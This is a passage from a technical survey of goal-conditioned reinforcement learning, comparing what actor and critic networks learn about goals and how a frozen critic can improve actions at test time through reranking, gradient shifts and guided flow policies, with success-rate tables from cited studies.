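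The robot tasks differ in whether a distant goal needs a new action. When an arm had to move its gripper farther than in training, it could use the same movements for longer, and weighted cloning's success fell only from 100% to 89%. When the arm had to slide a puck farther, success fell from 73% to 17%. The puck leaves the arm's reach, so the arm must hit it harder from the start. Planning invariance can't help because a hit that suits a nearer waypoint would leave the puck short of the goal.

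### Larger networks

In the maze experiments of *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, adding layers to a cloned actor, the decision transformer, had no effect on its success with state-goal pairs absent from its training data. Ten times as much data barely improved it. Neither change adds the missing pairs, but replacing goals in the data provides some of them.

Enlarging a critic helped much more in the box-moving study. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* enlarged the critic from two layers of 256 units to two blocks of four layers, with 1,024 units in each layer. The agents trained on moving two of three boxes and then had to move all three. The larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test success, both for critics that learn from their own estimates and for those that learn from observed outcomes. The researchers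 found that the critic's size mattered more than which way it learned.

The contrast suggests that critics gain more from size than actors do, but the two studies also used different training data. The cloned actors learned from a fixed dataset and only from pairs within a trajectory. The critics learned from 500 million transitions collected during training, and also from pairs that spanned different trajectories. A larger actor might gain more if its training included such pairs too.

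Much deeper networks can also improve a complete goal-reaching agent. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive RL agents with networks of up to 1,024 layers, compared with the usual two to five. The agents explored simulated movement and manipulation tasks without demonstrations or rewards. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper agents also learned different kinds of behaviour. Such a gain could come from a critic that ranks actions better, an actor that follows its critic more closely, or a more capable agent collecting better data. Separating these causes requires enlarging the actor and the critic of the same agent one at a time, and testing each version on start-goal pairs left out of its training.

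## Do estimating value and choosing an action need the same information about the goal?

Estimating how far away a goal is and choosing a step towards it can require different information about the goal. Two goals at the same distance in opposite directions have the same value but need opposite actions. If the actor receives a compressed encoding of the goal that was learned for estimating state values, the encoding may leave out the direction. An encoding keeps the direction if it preserves the value of every action or the distance to the goal from every state.

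### Two goals at the same distance

HIQL's upper actor usually passes the lower actor a short vector instead of a complete subgoal, such as an image or many joint angles. The lower actor picks an action from the current state and this vector. The vector comes from an inner layer of the critic, which HIQL trains only to estimate state values. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) argues that this layer can discard information the lower actor needs.

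Their example is an agent on a number line that moves one unit left or right per step. The table compares two ways to encode a goal for an agent at 0.

| Goal | Distance | Signed difference | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right |

The value depends only on the distance, so a critic can calculate it exactly from either encoding. But an actor that receives only the distance gets the same input for both goals. If the goals are equally common, it steps the wrong way half the time, however long it trains.

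The critic's values indicate the direction to the goal only through how they change between neighbouring positions. For goal 1, position 1 has a higher value than position −1, so an agent that knew the goal and could evaluate both positions would go right. The distance from the current position to the goal isn't enough to make this comparison.

### Value sufficiency and action sufficiency

To make the argument general, let S be the state, G the goal, A the best action, V the optimal value and Z = φ(S, G) the encoding. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | W) measures how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X when W is already known. Hyeon and colleagues define two quantities:

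Δ_V = I(V; G | S, Z)

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, Z)

Δ_V is the value information that the encoding loses, and Δ_A is the action information that it loses. An encoding is value-sufficient if Δ_V = 0, so that the state and the encoding determine the value. It is action-sufficient if Δ_A = 0, so that knowing the full goal would not help to predict the best action. (Δ_A is unrelated to the action gap.)

The lost action information limits how good the lower actor can be. The actor's error, measured as the average divergence between the optimal action probabilities and its own, equals a modelling error plus Δ_A. More data or better training can reduce the modelling error, but only a different encoding can reduce Δ_A.

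For a value-sufficient encoding, the lost action information is

Δ_A = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

Here I(A; G | S, V) is how much information the goal still gives about the best action once the value is known, and I(A; Z | S, V) is how much of that information the encoding keeps. On the number line, with both goals equally likely, knowing the value doesn't help determine which way to go, so the goal gives one bit. The signed difference keeps that bit but the distance loses it, so for the distance Δ_A = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, even though the value is exact.

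An encoding can also be action-sufficient without being value-sufficient. An encoding that contains only "left" or "right" determines the best action for a goal at any distance but not the goal's value.

How much action information the value leaves out depends on the environment. In the middle of an open room, goals at the same distance can lie in any direction, so distance alone doesn't determine which way to move. At the end of a dead-end corridor, every goal outside the corridor requires the same first step, so an encoding of distance alone omits nothing needed to choose that step.

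### Measuring the loss on a small grid

Hyeon and colleagues calculated both losses exactly in a task small enough to solve by exhaustive search. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid moves in four directions and can pick up or put down a red cube and a blue cube. Each goal specifies one cube and the cell where it should end up, which gives 32 goals. Removing trivial cases left 120,960 state-goal pairs.

They compared four hand-made encodings. Some also include which cube to move or whether the agent is holding one.

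| Main content of the encoding | Δ_V | Δ_A |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions of agent, cube and target | 0 | 0 |
| Directions only | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances only | 0 | 0.08 |
| Optimal value only | 0 | 0.23 |

For each encoding, the test policy averaged the optimal action probabilities over all goals that shared a code in the current state. It then attempted 600 tasks 50 times each. Each attempt allowed six more steps than the shortest solution, enough to make and undo about three wrong moves.

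The policy given only directions tended to succeed, even though its encoding loses most of the value information. The policy given only the optimal value often failed, and the one given distances did somewhat better. Across these encodings and a library of 2,000 random ones, success was much more closely related to Δ_A than to Δ_V.

The close match with Δ_A is partly due to the test's design. The policy is the best possible imitation of the optimal policy for a given encoding, so Δ_A is exactly the divergence between the two policies. The experiment shows that an encoding can give exact values but poor actions. It doesn't measure how often a trained network would learn such an encoding.

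### Learning the encoding with the actor

To test trained networks, Hyeon and colleagues made HIQL's encoder part of the lower actor, so that AWR trains both together. They prove that if the actor's loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss, Δ_A is at most ε. The proof assumes that the training actions are optimal, which AWR only approximates. It also covers only the state-goal pairs that the actor trains on, so an encoding could still lose action information for held-out goals.

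One experiment replaced the upper actor with OGBench's own planner, which gave the lower actor correct subgoals from an optimal path. On the cube tasks, the lower actor succeeded much more often with the actor's encoding than with the critic's. The critic's values still rose along the optimal path in most cases, so the critic had learned the order of the states. But this check, like Kang and colleagues' score for ordering states, never includes a wrong step.

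The researchers then tested complete agents, which combine HIQL with OTA. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows the better of GCIQL and GCIVL, which do not use subgoals.

| Task and data | Critic's encoding | Actor's encoding | Best without subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, play | 26 | 42 | 69 |
| Two cubes, noisy | 25 | 29 | 20 |
| Three cubes, play | 16 | 41 | 30 |
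| Three cubes, noisy | 9 | 19 | 14 |
| Four cubes, play | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Four cubes, noisy | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Scene, play | 56 | 78 | 54 |
| Cube from images | 5 | 53 | 13 |
| Scene from images | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The actor's encoding did better in every task. The gain was largest on Cube with image inputs, from 5% to 53%, and smallest on two cubes with noisy data, from 25% to 29%. GCIQL still did best on two cubes with play data, so a better encoding doesn't always make subgoals worthwhile.

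The actor's encoding did better even though it was trained on a narrower range of goals. The actor's goals were all later states from the same trajectory, while 30% of the critic's were random states. One might have expected those random goals to help the critic's encoding carry over better to the test goals, which include arrangements of several cubes that a single trajectory may not connect.

Action sufficiency alone does not explain the gains. A complete subgoal loses no information, but using it unencoded gave only 27% on two cubes and 23% on three with play data. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant details that make the subgoal hard for the upper actor to predict. An encoding trained to reconstruct the whole goal reached 35% and 24%.

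A good encoding must therefore be easy to predict as well as useful for choosing actions. On three cubes, the upper actor's average squared error in predicting the code for a correct subgoal was 0.45 with the actor's encoding and 0.66 with the critic's. This suggests the actor's encoding is also easier to predict, if the two encodings use the same scale. But easier prediction can't explain the gains in the test with correct subgoals, because that test didn't use an upper actor.

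### Encodings that preserve action values

The objection to value-based encodings concerns V(s, g), not Q(s, a, g). Suppose an encoding z = φ(s, g) preserves Q for every action, so that some function q satisfies

Q(s, a, g) = q(s, a, z) for every a

argmax over a of Q(s, a, g) = argmax over a of q(s, a, z)

The right-hand side of the second line doesn't contain g, so the state and the encoding determine the set of best actions. If several actions tie and the agent chooses among them at random, the encoding is action-sufficient.

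The five-cell corridor shows the difference. From cell 3, goals 1 and 5 have the same state value but different action values.

| Goal | Q for left | Q for right | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −2.71 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −2.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

An encoding that preserves V at cell 3 can merge the two goals, but one that preserves both Q values cannot.

The objection therefore applies to encodings learned from state values, as in HIQL, GCIVL and QRL, if the encoding can change with the state. It doesn't apply to encodings that preserve the action values of GCIQL or CRL. However, GCIQL also trains a state-value network, and the objection can apply to an encoding taken from that network. For CRL, the encoding preserves the action that the critic ranks highest, which may not be the best action.

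Hyeon and colleagues tested this by learning the encoding from action values and freezing it before training the actors. The actors succeeded 42% of the time with two cubes and 32% with three, compared with 42% and 41% for the actor's encoding and 26% and 16% for the state-value encoding. The action-value and state-value encoders were both frozen, so training the encoder together with the actor can't fully explain why the actor's encoding did better than the state-value encoding.

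In practice, an encoding preserves Q only approximately, and small errors can erase the direction to the goal. In the earlier long corridor, with a discount factor of 0.99, the correct action 50 steps from the goal is worth 0.605 and the wrong one 0.593. If the encoding contained only the distance, the critic would have to give both actions the same value, about 0.599. Each estimate would be off by only 0.006, which adds almost nothing to a squared-error loss, but the actor would have no information about the direction. A compressed encoding trained on action values could therefore lose the direction for distant goals. This may be one reason the actor's encoding did better on three cubes, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

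### Describing a goal by its distance from every state

An encoding learned from state values can also keep the direction if it depends only on the goal. *HIQL* (2023) includes a proof that, when outcomes are deterministic, an encoding φ(g) from which one can calculate V(s, g) for every state is enough for an optimal policy. This is consistent with the number-line example, where goals −1 and 1 are equally far from position 0 but are 2 steps and 0 steps away from position 1. An encoding that stays the same as the agent moves must give the correct distances from both positions, so it cannot merge the two goals.

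This requirement doesn't apply to the distance encoding, which changes with the agent's position. In its experiments, *HIQL* also uses an encoding that takes the state as an input because this worked better, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, make the goal-only idea explicit by describing a goal with its distances from all states. The five-cell corridor gives these lists:

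| Goal | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 | From cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The entry for cell 3 is the same for both goals, but the entries for its neighbours differ. For goal 1, cell 2 is closer than cell 4, so an actor in cell 3 should go left. For goal 5, cell 4 is closer, so the actor should go right. Park and colleagues prove that such a list always contains enough information for an optimal policy.

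Hyeon and colleagues object that a goal-only encoding must keep too much information. If two different goals had the same code, their values would be equal from every state, including the state that is itself one of the goals. That state would then have a value of 0 for both goals, which is impossible if only the goal itself has a value of 0. An exact encoding must therefore give every goal a different code, even when goals differ only in details that don't matter for control.

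This argument assumes that every difference between two states makes them different goals. Park and colleagues instead count two observations as the same goal if they show the same underlying situation, such as two images of one block position under different lighting. Every state is then as far from one image as from the other, so the encoding can discard the lighting. The encoding must still distinguish two arm postures if the agent has to reach a particular one.

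Listing every distance is impractical for a robot with continuous states, so the practical method trains GCIQL with a state value of the form ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) and uses φ(g) to encode the goal for a separately trained agent. With GCIVL as that agent, average success on 13 tasks rose from 34% with the original goals to 41%. Success rose from 35% to 60% on the two-cube task and from 46% to 72% on Scene, but fell from 47% to 31% on a task where an ant robot had to dribble a ball.

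With image inputs, the encoding was best or tied for best in five of seven tasks, but success on two button puzzles fell from 22% and 65% to 0%. GCIVL without a learned encoding also fell to 0% on both puzzles when it processed the state and goal images separately, so separate processing is a more likely cause than a loss of direction.

The form of an encoding can matter even when no information is lost. In a puzzle where pressing a button also switches its neighbours, Park and colleagues described each board by its exact distances from 64 random boards. Each board still had a unique code, but the agent learned faster and reached more goals. The agent also used this encoding for states. The distances came from solving the puzzle beforehand, so the result shows only what an ideal encoding could do.

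### Extracting a policy from the distance function

If a distance function contains the direction, the agent might not need to train a second critic. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing a policy extracted directly from the function that supplied the encoding with one produced by passing the encoding to GCIVL, which trained a new critic. Both critics learned by GCIVL's method, so the main difference was the form of the network. The table gives success rates in percent.

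| Task | Directly from the distance function | With a second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 58 | 28 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 17 | 28 |
| Ant with ball | 16 | 21 |
| Two cubes | 42 | 49 |
| Scene | 50 | 71 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 13 | 24 |

Direct extraction did worse in five of the six tasks. The researchers suggest that a dot product of two vectors is enough to describe goals but too restrictive to guide actions. In an ant maze, for example, the ant's position may be enough to encode a goal, but controlling the ant also depends on its joint angles.

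This explanation does not fit the large ant maze, where direct extraction doubled the success rate. This may be because the second critic's ordinary network generalises badly across walls, as Kang and colleagues found for GCIVL.

### What actor and critic networks learn

Evidence from agents that are not goal-conditioned also suggests that actors and critics use different information. Many agents use the same early layers for the actor and the critic to save computation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's loss dominates, these shared layers may become good for predicting values but poor for improving the policy.

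Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the actor and critic each learn when their layers are separate. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many levels each. The table shows how much information each network's features contained, relative to those of a shared network, for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation.

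| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features contained more information about actions, while the critic's contained more about the level and how the game unfolds. The actor's features also gained information about values, which is surprising because its separate layers weren't trained to predict them. The researchers attribute this gain to the data, because the critic influences which actions the agent learns and therefore which observations it collects. The actor's features did not capture a significantly different share of the available value information.

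In the paper's example of why the two networks might diverge, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor's best action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the value depends on how many parts are left. If a shared encoding keeps only the value, the agent can't tell good parts from defective ones, and its best policy is to reject everything.

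Separate networks also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so their advantage wasn't just extra capacity. Garcin and colleagues prove that the expected loss of return on new levels is at most proportional to the square root of the amount of information about the level in the actor's features. The critic's features contain more of this information, which is a reason to keep them out of the actor. The bound applies only to the actor, so it doesn't show that the critic generalises worse.

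Value information can still help an actor. Phasic policy gradient, a related algorithm, periodically trains the actor's features to predict values on large and varied batches, which improved performance. The researchers suggest the benefit comes from value information common to many levels. The critics in this study estimate state values, so it doesn't show whether a critic that estimates action values would develop features closer to the actor's.

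### Whether policies or values are simpler to represent

A policy can be much simpler than its value function. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs a task in which the agent works through a logic circuit. Each action calculates the output of one gate if its inputs are known, and the agent gets a reward if the final gate outputs 1. Roughly speaking, the policy only has to pick a gate whose inputs are known, but the critic has to work out the whole circuit's output to give the correct value at the start. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers and a size polynomial in the circuit's size can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal Q-function.

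In another of the paper's tasks, estimating the value and choosing an action are both hard. The agent can try to find variable settings that make a logical formula true, for a reward of 1, or give up at once for 0.5. The best first action depends on whether such settings exist, so choosing it is as hard as estimating the value.

State values can also be simpler than the policy. Suppose each of 100 buttons opens a different door, in no particular order. Every door is one press away, so V is the same for all 100 goals, but the actor must learn which button opens which door. Q must also encode this mapping, because it is highest for the correct button.

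An exact Q always determines the best actions, so when there are only a few actions, a policy can choose one by comparing their Q-values. With continuous actions, the best action can change abruptly while the values change gradually, as in the example of the goal that moves behind a wall. The policy may therefore be harder for a smooth actor network to fit than the values are for the critic.

Feng and Zhong also fitted networks of several sizes to the policies and action values of trained agents in four simulated control tasks. In every case, the error was larger for the action values than for the policy, relative to how much each varied. But the policies came from TD3, whose actor is itself a neural network, so it is unsurprising that another network could imitate them. Each agent also had only one task, so the comparison doesn't show which function becomes harder to represent as the number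 of goals grows.

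## Does the agent reach more goals when the critic helps choose the action?

Agents usually reach more goals when the critic chooses among actions that resemble the data. Across 30 goal-reaching tasks, agents succeeded 68% of the time when an implicit Q-learning critic picked the best of several actions sampled from a cloned policy, compared with 48% for actors trained with the same kind of critic. Following the critic's gradient away from the data can make an agent much worse. The experiments show that actors don't use all of the critic's information, but none of the experiments compares goals seen in training with goals held out of it.

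### What a gain at test time shows

The basic test freezes a trained critic and changes only how the agent uses it. Suppose an actor reaches 40% of its goals by itself, but 60% when the agent samples four actions from it at each step and executes the one with the highest Q(s, a, g). Neither network has changed, so the critic probably held information that the actor did not use.

Sampling can help even without a critic, because random actions sometimes free an agent that is stuck. To control for this, an experiment can draw the same four actions and execute one at random. The actor must also be the same with and without the critic. If the critic ranks samples from a cloned policy but the baseline is an actor trained another way, the gain may come partly from the difference between the policies.

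A failure to improve is harder to interpret, because the samples may include few good actions for any critic to find.

### Errors in states met at test time

An actor may ignore useful information because it has drifted into states that its data do not cover. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park and colleagues tested this by measuring the squared difference between an actor's action and an expert's. They averaged it over three sets of states:

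- **Training error:** states from the 95% of recorded trajectories used for training.
- **Validation error:** states from the other 5%.
- **Evaluation error:** states the agent visits when it acts for itself.

The researchers trained agents offline on six tasks in ant mazes, a kitchen and robot-hand manipulation, then let them continue learning through interaction. In many of the tasks, the evaluation error fell while the other two errors stayed flat. The evaluation error was the best predictor of performance. They conclude that offline methods may already learn a policy that is about as good as possible on familiar states, and that performance depends mainly on how the policy generalises to the states it reaches.

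However, a flat error may still be large. These actors were trained with AWR, which often uses less of the critic's information than DDPG+BC does, so they may also have had room to improve on familiar states. The researchers acknowledge that the measure also penalises an actor for choosing a different but equally good action.

None of these six agents received a goal as input, but a further experiment used a goal-conditioned cloned policy in an ant maze. The researchers replaced each of the ant's two position coordinates with 32 numbers computed from it. The transformation was smooth and reversible, so the new input contained the same information. Training and validation errors were nearly identical for both inputs, but with the new one the evaluation error was lower and the agent performed substantially better.

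This shows that generalising to new states can matter a lot for a goal-reaching agent. It doesn't show how well the policy handles a new goal from a familiar state, because a state missing from the data forms a new pair with every goal.

### Shifting the actor's action

Park and colleagues propose two ways to use the critic in these states. On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the actor's action and moves it in the direction that increases the critic's value fastest:

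a ← a + β ∇Q(s, a)

where ∇Q is the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action and β sets the size of the step. Both networks stay frozen.

In the earlier three-action example, the critic's value was −(a − 0.8)², and AWR with α = 3 gave the action 0.29. The critic's slope at that action is 2 × (0.8 − 0.29) = 1.02.

| β | Action after the shift | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
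| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.26 |

A step that is too large overshoots the peak, and the peak itself lies outside the data.

The other method, test-time training (TTT), keeps the critic frozen but continues to update the actor, using a mixture of recorded states and states the agent encounters during evaluation. It trains the actor to increase the critic's value without moving far from the original policy. Unlike OPEX, TTT can apply what it learns in one state to later ones.

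The researchers compared OPEX and TTT on eight tasks with the original actor and with reranking, in which the critic chose among 16 sampled actions. Both methods outperformed the two alternatives in many tasks, often by a large margin. The step size β for OPEX ranged from 0.0003 in the kitchen to 1 for some walking and running robots, so OPEX needs tuning for each kind of task.

The OPEX result is good evidence that the critic held unused information, because OPEX shifted the actions without changing the actor or the critic. It is weaker evidence that the problem lay in unfamiliar states. The actors were trained with AWR, so shifting their actions might have helped just as much in states from the dataset. Applying OPEX only in familiar states, or to an actor trained with DDPG+BC, would help separate these explanations. Each task had a single objective, so the result doesn't show whether OPEX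 helps an agent reach new goals.

### Letting the critic choose among samples

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested reranking more directly on goal-reaching agents in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a cloned policy without any information from a critic, froze it, and then trained a critic separately. At each step, the agent uses the critic to rerank N actions sampled from the policy.

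The cloned policy is a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. Different noise produces different actions, so the policy can generate actions that go around either side of an obstacle instead of an average of the two.

The researchers tested the method on five tasks in each of six OGBench environments. They used a GCIQL critic and a transitive critic, which estimates long distances by combining shorter ones. For comparison, they trained ordinary agents in which each kind of critic guided the actor's training. The table gives success rates in percent.

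| Environment | Cloned policy alone | GCIQL, trained actor | GCIQL, reranking | Transitive, trained actor | Transitive, reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 25 | 31 | 34 | 46 | 49 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 7 | 19 | 50 | 54 | 61 |
| Ant with ball | 15 | 78 | 93 | 74 | 74 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 21 | 26 |
| Scene | 31 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 78 |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 1 | 28 | 84 | 35 | 54 |
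| Average | 14 | 48 | 68 | 51 | 57 |

With GCIQL, reranking raised the average from 47.89% to 68.49%. The puzzle accounts for almost half of this gain. With the transitive critic, the average rose by only about 6 points, and more than half of that also came from the puzzle.

Comparing the cloned policy with a trained actor changes more than the critic's role at test time, because the two have different weights. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on the button puzzle by adding reranking to the actor that had trained with the GCIQL critic. Success rose from 32% with one action to 64% with two candidates and 72% with four. The actor's training was the same in every case, so this is the study's strongest evidence that a trained actor had not used all of its critic's information.

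The averages in the table may overstate the benefit because the researchers chose N separately for each task, keeping whichever of six values from 1 to 32 had the highest average success over five training runs. Someone who could not test the agent on its goals would not know which value to choose.

In three of the five large ant maze tasks, the chosen number of sampled actions with GCIQL was 1, so the critic had no alternatives to choose from. On one of those tasks, the reranking agent reportedly succeeded 11% of the time, while the cloned policy alone succeeded 24% of the time. Both should execute a single sample from the same policy, so the two evaluations may have differed in some other way.

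Reranking with even a simple Q-learning critic, which lacks GCIQL's method of avoiding unrecorded actions during training, averaged about 61% success. But it never succeeded on three of the five humanoid maze tasks, where the cloned policy alone succeeded 13%, 2% and 8% of the time.

Reranking does not always beat a trained actor. In Töpperwien and colleagues' medium ant maze, reranking did worse than DDPG+BC with both critics they tested, and far worse with GCIQL's. In the large ant maze, Lin and colleagues report an 88% success rate for an ordinary CRL actor, well above any of their reranking agents.

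### How many candidates?

More candidates make it likelier that the agent samples a good action, but also likelier that it samples a bad action that the critic overrates. Suppose 10% of a cloned policy's samples are good and 1% are bad actions that the critic rates above everything else. The rest are mediocre, and the critic correctly rates them below the good ones. The agent executes a good action if its N samples include at least one good action and no overrated one, which has probability

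0.99^N − 0.89^N

This is 10% for one candidate, 53% for eight, and 70% for 16 or 32. With 64 candidates it falls back to 53%.

Lin and colleagues varied N on two environments. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment, policy and critic | N = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes, cloned policy, GCIQL | 5 | 69 | 77 | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Two cubes, cloned policy, transitive | 5 | 19 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 11 |
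| Puzzle, cloned policy, GCIQL | 0 | 32 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 76 |
| Puzzle, trained actor, GCIQL | 32 | 64 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 66 |

Success on the two-cube tasks rose from 5% with one sampled action to 69% when the GCIQL critic chose between two. The agent makes this choice at every step, so a small improvement in each action can add up over an episode. Sampling more actions does not explain the gain by itself, because when the agent drew 32 actions and executed one at random, it succeeded 7% of the time, the same as the cloned policy with one sample.

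The two-cube results also show that using too many candidates can eliminate the advantage over a trained actor. With 32 candidates, the GCIQL agent scored 62%, compared with 67% for the trained actor in the main results. The transitive agent scored 11%, compared with 21% for the trained actor.

The extra computation was modest. All the samples pass through the policy together, so the median decision took about half a millisecond with any number of candidates from 2 to 32. Larger policies would take longer.

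### Do trained actors drift away from the data?

Lin and colleagues argue that an actor trained on a critic's values can drift towards actions that the critic overrates. To measure this, they trained three actors on the task where an ant moves a ball. One only cloned the data, another used weighted cloning similar to AWR, and the third maximised the critic's value with a cloning term.

Each action was reduced to two numbers, and a region was marked that should contain 95% of the cloned policy's actions. The region excluded 6.8% of the cloned actor's actions, 31.3% of the weighted actor's and 16.8% of the value-maximising actor's. Actions outside the region tended to have higher critic values.

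This confirms that the critic moved the actors, but not that the movement was harmful. If good actions are rare in the data, an actor that follows an accurate critic should choose them more often than a cloned policy does. The weighted actor moved furthest, even though weighted cloning only gives some recorded actions more weight. The region also describes the cloned policy's usual actions, so an action outside it may still occur in the data.

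Another experiment supports this caution. On the two-cube tasks, it varied how strongly a pessimistic critic lowered the values of actions missing from the data. The actor stayed closest to the cloned policy at a strength of 2 but succeeded most often at a strength of 10. Success declined at higher strengths, perhaps because the critic could no longer distinguish good actions from mediocre ones.

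The puzzle results give only weak evidence of harmful drift. With reranking, the trained actor reached at most 72% and the cloned policy 78%, but the standard deviations were 11 and 8 points. A clearer test would be to execute the unusual actions and compare their returns with those of the cloned policy's actions.

### Guiding an action as it forms

Reranking can only choose among the actions a policy samples. With a flow policy, the critic can influence the action while the policy is still generating it from noise. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Q-Guided Flow (QGF), which keeps both the cloned policy and the critic frozen.

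At time t, between 0 and 1, the unfinished action is a_t and the policy computes a velocity v, the direction and speed in which to change it. QGF repeats three operations:

1. Predict the finished action by following the current velocity to the end: â = a_t + (1 − t)v.
2. Compute the slope of the critic's value at this predicted action.
3. Add the slope, multiplied by a guidance weight w, to the velocity and take one small step.

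Suppose t = 0.5, a_t = 0.1 and v = 0.6. The predicted action is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If the critic's value is −(a − 0.8)², its slope at 0.4 is 0.8. With w = 0.5, the velocity becomes 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. A step of length 0.1 then moves the action to 0.20, compared with 0.16 without the critic.

The predicted action matters because the critic has learned only from finished actions. An earlier method, QFQL, takes the critic's slope at the unfinished action instead. The most exact alternative is to calculate how a change in the unfinished action would affect the finished one, but this is slow and very sensitive to noise.

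Zhou and colleagues compared these methods, each with a GCIQL-style critic, on 20 single-task problems from OGBench. The policy chose five actions at a time. The table shows success rates in percent. It includes GradStep, which, like OPEX, shifts only the finished action, and EDP, an actor trained to maximise the critic's value while staying near the data.

| Method | Three cubes | Four cubes | 4 × 4 puzzle | Scene |
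|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradStep: shift the finished action | 19 | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| QFQL: guide with the slope at the unfinished action | 50 | 4 | 34 | 87 |
| QGF: guide with the slope at the predicted action | 70 | 7 | 48 | 87 |
| EDP: train the actor on the critic | 74 | 14 | 38 | 78 |

QGF did better than the trained actor on the puzzle and Scene but worse on both sets of cube tasks. Test-time guidance can therefore match a trained actor, but these results do not show that it generally makes better use of the critic. GradStep's low scores suggest that guiding an action while the policy is generating it works better than correcting it afterwards, at least for flow policies.

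QGF also did better than reranking four candidates. Reranking 16 candidates was slightly better than QGF but needed far more computation. Reranking four QGF-guided actions matched the 16-candidate result.

The quality of the critic mattered more than that of the cloned policy. Training the critic on a quarter or half of the data lowered performance on some tasks, but training the policy on these smaller amounts instead made little difference. In Park and colleagues' ant maze, by contrast, the success of an AWR actor depended mainly on the actor's data.

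Zhou and colleagues also tested goal-conditioned agents on 25 harder tasks. QGF did best in four of the five environments, and QFQL did better than QGF in the easiest one, a button puzzle. The comparison included only methods that use the critic's gradient at test time, so it does not measure how many more goals an agent reaches with guidance than without it.

### When a higher value means a worse action

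QFQL found actions with even higher critic values than reranking did, but it succeeded less often than QGF. QFQL's actions were also the furthest from the data. It was therefore closing the value gap by finding actions that the critic overrated.

A critic can be exactly right about every recorded action and still be misleading about how to change an action. *RetraQ* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where each action is two numbers, u and v, and v is 0 in all the data. One critic could estimate the value as u + 0.75v and another as u − 0.75v. Both give the same value for every recorded action, but the first estimate rises as v increases and the second falls, and the data cannot determine which is right.

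Real robot actions can have a similar structure. A smooth movement coordinates many joints, so useful actions may occupy a small part of the space of possible actions. The critic's slope can point out of this region. RetraQ uses a frozen flow policy to limit the damage:

1. It computes the critic's slope at the policy's action.
2. It uses the flow policy to weaken the parts of the slope that lead away from the data.
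3. It moves the action along the remaining slope, then uses the flow policy again to pull the result back towards the data.

The last operation, pulling the action back, is necessary because even a step in a good direction can leave a curved region. In a controlled problem with 16-dimensional actions, following the raw slope gave actions with a predicted score of 1.50 and a true score of −16.8. Filtering the slope without pulling the action back gave a predicted score of 0.68 and a true score of −0.58. When the action was also pulled back, the two scores differed by at most 0.07.

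The filter works less well as actions get more complex. With 512-dimensional actions, it removed little of the misleading slope. RetraQ's guarantees also require the critic to be accurate on the data, so it cannot fix a critic that misranks actions in that data.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that plugs in a phone charger. They applied guidance only at two critical moments, when the robot was about to lower the plug and when the plug was very close to the socket. The cloned policy acted unchanged the rest of the time. They also discarded any shift caused by the critic if it was larger than a fixed size.

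The critics learned from 270 forked attempts. In each attempt, the robot started near one of the critical moments and executed a varied set of actions, then the cloned policy finished the task. This resembles the difference-in-return test described earlier, because attempts from nearly the same state differ mainly in their first actions. The starting states did not match exactly, since the phone and cable could lie in slightly different positions.

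Over 60 trials per method, the table gives success rates in percent with each of two critics.

| Method | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no critic | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Pull towards the data, no critic | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Raw slope, then pull towards the data | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| RetraQ | 76.7 | 73.3 |

The improvement over the cloned policy is statistically significant with the first critic (p = 0.02) but not quite with the second (p = 0.06). Pulling the action towards the data without using a critic produces little of this gain. Another method that used the first critic and took steps of the same median size never succeeded, so whether the critic helped or harmed the agent depended on how the agent used it.

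The researchers also trained the policy to reproduce RetraQ's improved actions, without further practice on the robot. The retrained policy succeeded 60% of the time, about as often as the original. Its training used larger shifts than the test-time experiment, so the result doesn't prove that the policy was unable to learn from the critic's value estimates.

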